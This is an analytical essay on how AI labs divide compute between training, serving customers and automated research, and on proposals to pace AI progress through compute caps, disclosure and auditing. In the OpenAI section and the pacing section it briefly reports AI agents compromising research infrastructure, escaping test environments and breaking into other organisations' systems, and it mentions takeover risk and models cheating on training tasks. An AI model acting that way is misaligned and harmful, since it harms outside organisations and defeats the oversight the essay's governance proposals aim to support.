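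Capacity for requests with long inputs runs short first, and coding agents, including those that do research, typically make such requests. There were some signs of scarcity by the spring of 2026. Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours, and the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. At higher prices, a lab would lose more revenue by taking chips from customers. Research on serving models with less compute would also become more valuable, because a lab that halves the compute per token can free half its serving chips without losing customers.

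### The case for equal spending

Labs can also reduce the compute they need for serving by using more for training. A smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one and needs less compute each time someone uses it. Conversely, a model with less training can often do as well if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this tradeoff should keep the amounts of compute a lab uses for training and serving roughly equal.

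Suppose ten times as much training compute lets a lab use a tenth as much inference compute for the same quality. A lab that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each, which cuts its total from 101 to 20. Any other unequal split can be improved in the same way, so the total is lowest when the lab uses the same amount for both.

In the general case, increasing training compute by β powers of ten saves α powers of ten of inference compute. If a lab starts with T on training and I on inference and moves a small distance t along this trade-off, its total becomes

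T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

At the split that uses the least total compute, a small change in either direction leaves the total unchanged. This requires βT = αI, so training's share of compute is α ÷ (α + β). If a tenfold increase in training compute cut inference compute a hundredfold, training should get two-thirds of the total.

The best split of compute between training and inference stays close to even under moderate changes in the trade-off between them. Inference should get ten times as much compute as training only if a tenfold increase in training compute would reduce inference compute by just 20% or so. Epoch AI relies on a survey by Villalobos and Atkinson, which found that most techniques cut compute about tenfold on one side by increasing it somewhat more than tenfold on the other. Each technique works only over a limited range, so the argument fails for a lab that has already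 used them all to reduce inference compute.

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, with training and inference in place of experiments and researchers, so it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1.

Epoch AI's argument covers only one model's final training run and the inference its users then need. OpenAI's roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025 doesn't confirm it, because most R&D compute goes to experiments rather than final runs. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs and about $2 billion on inference for users. That split would minimize total spending if a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed for inference by 44%. The argument also assumes that labs can predict demand perfectly, and OpenAI may have misjudged how many people would use its models.

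Epoch AI treats inference as a pure cost, which makes sense if answering a customer's question does nothing for the next model. But a research agent's work can make the next model better or cheaper to run. Suppose the agents' work saves the lab half the cost of their inference on later models. Inference for research then effectively costs half as much, and when α and β are equal, the lab should spend twice as much on it as on training the model that the agents use. If the work saved the whole cost, the formula would set no limit on the number of agents, but in practice the lab would run out of chips to test the agents' ideas.

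Agents also use the model heavily, which makes it worth using more compute to train it. If they doubled the number of requests, the lab could maintain quality with the least total compute by increasing both training and inference compute by about 41%.

### Why one chip can't replace another

A large training run needs many chips at once, connected by a fast network. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI used 100,000 GPUs to train its GPT-6 Astra model. A lab can't assemble a group like that from spare chips in several data centres, and it can't easily lend some of the chips out during the run.

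Smaller jobs are more flexible. According to *Recycling the World Computer*, a presentation by Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin about the cloud company Modal, a job is suitable for idle GPUs if it can run in many parallel copies, survive interruptions and work with little communication between the copies. Evaluations, synthetic data generation and many small experiments fit this description well.

A chip's best use depends partly on its age. In the agent benchmark by Artificial Analysis, one H100-equivalent of Nvidia's newer GB300s supported about 16 times as many agents as one H100-equivalent of the older H200s. An experiment that depends mostly on arithmetic should run about equally well on an H100-equivalent of either. A lab with both would therefore do best to run agents and serve customers on the GB300s and run such experiments on the H200s. Moving 100,000 H100-equivalents of H200s from experiments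 to agents would add only as many agents as about 6,000 H100-equivalents of GB300s could support.

Some chips are more specialised still. Jalapeño, an OpenAI-designed inference chip, could serve either customers or research agents but would be of little use for training. Anthropic rents chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and engineers have to adapt a job's software before moving it from one type to another.

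Contracts limit how quickly the whole fleet can change. Briefly's *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'* quotes OpenAI as saying that it has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, and that capacity sometimes exceeds usage and sometimes falls short of it. The company tries to keep its contracts flexible across providers and types of hardware. It also had little choice but to rent, because in 2025 it couldn't finance its own data centres on competitive terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. When Microsoft uses its own chips to sell access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI gets part of the revenue but can't move those chips to research.

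### Idle chips at night

Customers use AI much more at some hours than at others, so a lab with enough chips for the peak has spare ones for the rest of the day. In an exchange on ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter, one contributor wondered whether labs run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. A reader replied that chips don't move so easily between research and inference, because each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to keep its chips close to 100% busy.

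At least two companies lend serving chips to research. In early 2025, DeepSeek used all its machines to serve customers at the daytime peak and moved some to research and training at night, according to its own description of the system, reprinted by Atlas Cloud. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Runway, which makes video models.

Demand at Runway peaks around 9 a.m. New York time and is lowest around 8 p.m., when it can be less than half the peak. A program uses the previous week's requests to calculate how many GPUs each model needs in each of five periods, such as weekday nights. It sets the number so that 98% of requests stay within the target waiting time. The remaining GPUs go to research.

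Runway can't lend every idle GPU, because without spare capacity, customers wait much longer when there is a sudden burst of requests. By Dorsey and Kafonek's rule of thumb, when 90% of the GPUs are busy, customers wait about ten times as long as a request takes to process, and at 98% they wait 50 times as long. Large groups of GPUs can safely be busier than small ones because random bursts partly cancel out. A group of four should be about 70% busy, while a group of 400 can go above 95%.

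Runway keeps research and customer workloads in separate clusters, so moving a machine between them takes 20 to 60 minutes. The separation prevents a faulty research job from interrupting service to customers and lets engineers test new software safely. When customers need the machines back, a program stops the research jobs on them and returns those jobs to the queue. Each research team also has a reserved quota on machines that never move, so long training runs can continue.

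The ChinaTalk reader may be right about research chips but wrong about the rest of the fleet. Runway's teams have fixed quotas but also borrow machines. A full research queue makes borrowing more attractive because an experiment is always ready to start. But the reader, who gave no source, was describing the largest labs, and Runway and DeepSeek have far fewer customers than OpenAI.

Suppose a large lab uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, and customer demand rises and falls smoothly between a peak and half that level. Average demand is then 75% of the peak, which leaves a quarter of the serving chip-hours spare. Lending all of them to research would increase research compute by 25%, though the actual gain would be smaller because moving chips takes time and some must be kept free for bursts of demand.

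Krishnan argues that American labs should sell more to users in Asia, who are awake while the West sleeps, because any revenue from a GPU that would otherwise sit idle at night is better than none. But a lab with useful experiments waiting could use those GPUs for research instead of selling access at a low price.

Automated researchers could use spare serving chips more easily than most experiments can. If an agent uses the same model as customers, the lab can send the agent's requests to the same servers and delay them when customer demand is high. The lab doesn't have to rebuild any machines for another cluster. Spare compute at night would therefore tend to go to researcher inference, even in a lab that needs experiment compute more.

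### OpenAI's restrictions of summer 2026

Security rules can also keep a job off an otherwise suitable chip. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the service that runs isolated software environments for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work, and OpenAI paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

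OpenAI imposed a more selective restriction on August 7, after early evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities. It required Astra to run in research environments with higher security. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of jobs were still paused until engineers could move them to environments that met the new standard. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was also on hold.

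The August rule created a natural experiment because it restricted Astra-class models while researchers could keep using others. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculated that this rise offset about 85% of the fall, which is possible only if other models started with nearly three times as many GPUs as Astra-class ones.

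| Per 100 GPUs at the start | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Researchers found other work for most of the GPUs within a week. In July they couldn't, because the shutdown affected a service that every class of model needed for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's data suggest that labs can move chips very quickly between similar research jobs. This weakens one objection to Tadepalli's account of Anthropic's acceleration, which is that labs may be slow to move their chips. However, moving chips between similar jobs is much easier than finding new ones or taking them from customers.

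The August rule may not have caused the whole shift. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so work on other models might have grown that week anyway. Astra's starting point was also unusual, because most of its experiments between July 20 and August 6, measured by GPU allocation, tested new safety and security measures, and some of these may have been about to finish. OpenAI describes the pattern only as consistent with substitution, but adds that researchers reported finding other uses for the restricted compute.

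A GPU that moves to another model may also produce less valuable research. Researchers had presumably chosen the Astra experiments because they expected to learn more from them. The total allocation fell by only about 2%, but progress could have slowed by much more.

The data cover only certain reinforcement-learning jobs, so they can't show whether chips moved between research and customers. If OpenAI had lost many customers that week, its researchers might have been unable to use the spare chips because of differences in hardware, location or security. The data also don't show whether OpenAI would take chips from paying customers to cover a shortage in research. Other models offset all but 15% of the Astra reduction, and the remaining compute could have gone to serving, to pre-training or to no job at all.

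## Could labs or governments limit the share given to AI research?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) links the calls to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Supporters call the idea "pacing", which *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines as intervening to delay when developers reach a given level of AI capability.

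Several proposals would limit the share of compute that labs give to AI research. Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to this research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). In a September post on its own measurements, Anthropic gave two examples of possible limits. A lab could reserve part of its compute for safety work or limit the share available to AI research agents.

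Reserving compute for safety work might hardly slow a lab down. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. If a lab doubled that share by taking chips from its other research, that research would drop from 94% to 88% of research compute, a cut of about 6%. The lab could instead take chips it uses to serve customers and leave its other research untouched.

Other proposals use different limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof suggests a hard cap on R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs in case labs evade the first two.

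OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would limit the models instead of the chips, based on their pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its AI systems well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that the measure has drawbacks. For example, it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at research.

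### Dean and Larsen's plan

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish how they use their compute and then move much of it away from research that makes AI more capable. They illustrate the change with an imaginary company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
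| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the 66% and 20% counted as capabilities compute. Customer use counts as capabilities compute when the company trains on the conversations or on paraphrases of them.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They expect that a year wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the time to agree on something more durable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that could serve this purpose. It would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available.

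Capping research compute has an advantage over delaying large training runs. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while the runs wait, the unused improvements pile up, which Lifland calls a "software overhang". Progress could jump when the runs resume, and in the meantime China could steal the algorithms.

### Logging, classifying, publishing and auditing

The plan starts with a database of every job on the company's chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need a record of their code and datasets. For inference, the company records the model, the number of tokens and usually the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids storing it.

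The company next converts the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities work. Spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use count as idle.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks, together with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that compute really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45% for a single report, but it would rise quickly over several. Sampling such a project only helps, however, if the company describes it honestly.

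At first, companies could include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law. Dean and Larsen would later have companies report them in financial filings or through another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

Finally, an outside auditor has to confirm that the visible chips do what the company reports and that the company isn't using other chips elsewhere. Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing depends on both checks. For example, a government could make labs wait before using a new model internally, but the rule would fail if a lab ran the model on unmonitored chips.

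Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong reason to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance.

### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and the inference that supports any of these. Automated researchers and most of their experiments would therefore share a single compute limit.

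Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) sets out criteria for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers must slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel or reorganise their work to get around the restriction. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all these requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves compute for safety research and for customers, whose access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They exempt "narrow" safety work and "narrow" product development, but would drop these exemptions if keeping them made the rules too hard to apply. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that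 speeds up AI progress.

Much product work is hard to classify. Suppose engineers rewrite the software that serves a model so that each chip can answer twice as many requests. Customers get cheaper answers, and the lab can also run twice as many research agents on the same chips. Other product work, such as changing the layout of a chat window, has no such effect.

Safety research raises the same problem. A better way to catch a model cheating on its training tasks makes the model more trustworthy and also improves the training. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, such work counts as capabilities research, so it would have to compete for chips inside the capped share, and a lab under pressure might drop it first.

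Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses very little compute as negligible, which makes sense for an accounting rule. But a quarter of the pre-training innovations Barnett studied needed a negligible number of operations, and no compute cap would do much to stop agents from finding more innovations like these.

### Two limits in the simple model

The Cobb-Douglas formula gives a rough idea of how much each kind of limit would slow research. Suppose AI does all the research labour and labour has a weight of *a* = 0.5, so that

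progress = √(researcher inference × experiment compute)

A lab that uses 66 of its 100 chips for research does best with 33 for automated researchers and 33 for experiments. Suppose a rule limits researcher inference to 12% of research compute, the share that Anthropic reported for AI-driven R&D in July. The automated researchers then keep about eight chips, and the lab moves the other 25 to experiments.

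| Rule | Chips for researchers | Chips for experiments | Progress compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 33 | 33 | 100% |
| Researchers held to 12%, freed chips unused | 7.9 | 33 | 49% |
| Researchers held to 12%, freed chips run experiments | 7.9 | 58.1 | 65% |
| All research cut from 66 chips to 20 | 10 | 10 | 30% |

Moving the freed chips to experiments recovers nearly a third of the lost progress. The cut to 20 chips leaves more compute for agents than the 12% limit does, but it slows progress far more because the lab can't make up for the loss by running more experiments. A government that restricted only agents would have to hold them to about 2.4% of research compute to slow the lab as much.

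OpenAI's experience in August also suggests that labs adapt quickly to narrow limits, since its researchers found other work for most of the GPUs they could no longer use for Astra-class models.

The calculation assumes that all research compute goes to agents or experiments, with none for final training runs or data generation. It also assumes that the lab starts from the best division, that copies never duplicate each other's work, and that doubling both inputs doubles progress. The next table changes these simplifying assumptions one at a time.

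| Assumption | Progress with researchers held to 12% | Progress with research cut from 66 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 65% | 30% |
| Researchers and experiments can't replace each other at all (σ = 0) | 24% | 30% |
| They are hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | 42% | 30% |
| They are easy to replace (σ = 2) | 82% | 30% |
| The best share for researchers is only 15% | over 99% | 30% |
| Research has diminishing returns to compute | 80% | 54% |

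The last row uses Parrack's guess that 3.5 times as much compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, which makes the effects of both limits much milder. The 15% in the row above is the share implied by Dean's forecast for late 2027. If that is also the best share, a 12% limit would have almost no effect. The limit would probably have no effect today, because researcher inference seems to take only 1 or 2% of OpenAI's research compute.

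The effect of a limit on agents depends heavily on whether it also covers the experiments they launch. If it does, and agents do all the research, the lab can use only 12% of its research compute, and progress falls to 12% in the basic case. If the limit covers only the agents themselves, progress falls to 65%. A government that adopted Anthropic's second example would first have to decide which of these the limit covers.

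Any cap on the share given to AI research allows more research as a lab's fleet of chips grows. A 20% share of a fleet 3.3 times as large contains as many chips as a 66% share of the original. If a lab's computing power quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, its fleet grows that much in about ten months. The cap would still delay progress, because an unrestricted lab would be further ahead by then. But to keep research from speeding up at all, a government would have to keep lowering the share or limit the number of chips.

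### Mislabelled and hidden compute

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. He expects governments to try it anyway, and fears they will choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. Dean and Larsen's plan is specific enough for others to criticise.

Its most obvious weakness is that companies choose the labels. A lab could call an experiment product development, or split it into parts that look harmless. Westover and Sheffield propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities research, and random samples would make large-scale relabelling risky. Dean and Larsen also expect some misreporting without fraud, because staff under pressure to meet a target will interpret the categories generously.

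Removing the exemptions would make cheating harder, but it would also take compute from safety research. The blog post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* puts the odds of a great future at 95% after a well-managed ten-year slowdown, 50% if harsh caps make no exception for safety, and 20% without any slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone who wants a slowdown can still care a lot about classifying research correctly.

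Hidden compute may be harder to deal with than false labels. Lifland points out that a lab could do its research with another company's publicly available models. The inference would then appear in the other company's accounts as ordinary customer use. Auditors could compare the two companies' records, but only if both had agreed to an audit.

### Competitors who don't join

A lab that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Dean and Larsen reply that verified reports would let each company see whether the others were slowing down too. This could encourage more companies to slow down, although it gives a determined rival no reason to stop. Legislation could bind every company in one country, but companies in other countries could carry on.

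Parrack thinks the United States has a big enough lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. By Parrack's estimate, one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If both labs start by giving 66% of their compute to research and only the American lab cuts its share to 20%, it would still have about 6% more research compute than the Chinese lab. With Dean and Larsen's 15% cap, it would have about 20% less.

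Slowing down might also set labs back less than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. Slowing down would also give American labs time to protect their models from theft, which could suddenly erase their lead. The comparison between single labs would look worse for the United States if China pooled its chips in one project.

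How long the slowdown has to last matters more than the exact cap. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

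Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Delayed benefits

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to bring great advances in medicine, science and poverty reduction. A slowdown would delay the advances that depend on better models, and some people would die of diseases that a model released sooner might have helped to cure.

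Dean and Larsen's plan would leave more compute for customers. In their illustration, the share of compute that serves customers without feeding into training rises from 19% to 51%, so a company could handle about 2.7 times as much use of its existing models. Hospitals and scientists could do more with the AI they already have, but they would have to wait for help with problems that only a better model can solve.

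In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) weighs these losses in an economic model. A lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but cannot reduce customers' services by more than a set amount and must let the lab reach each capability by a deadline.

Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers also wait longer for the improvements. If completing the transition to advanced AI would benefit customers enough, the regulator should take compute only from customers. Otherwise, it should take some from capability research as well.

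In Gan's main simulation, the regulator takes the compute from customers and uses most of it early. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

This is an argument against Dean and Larsen's proposal to move chips from research to customers, but it depends on how quickly safety research produces results. Lifland doubts that a year or two of work, even with AI doing much of it, would be enough to align superintelligent AI with confidence. In Gan's more dangerous case, catastrophe is still slightly more likely than not after the extra safety work.
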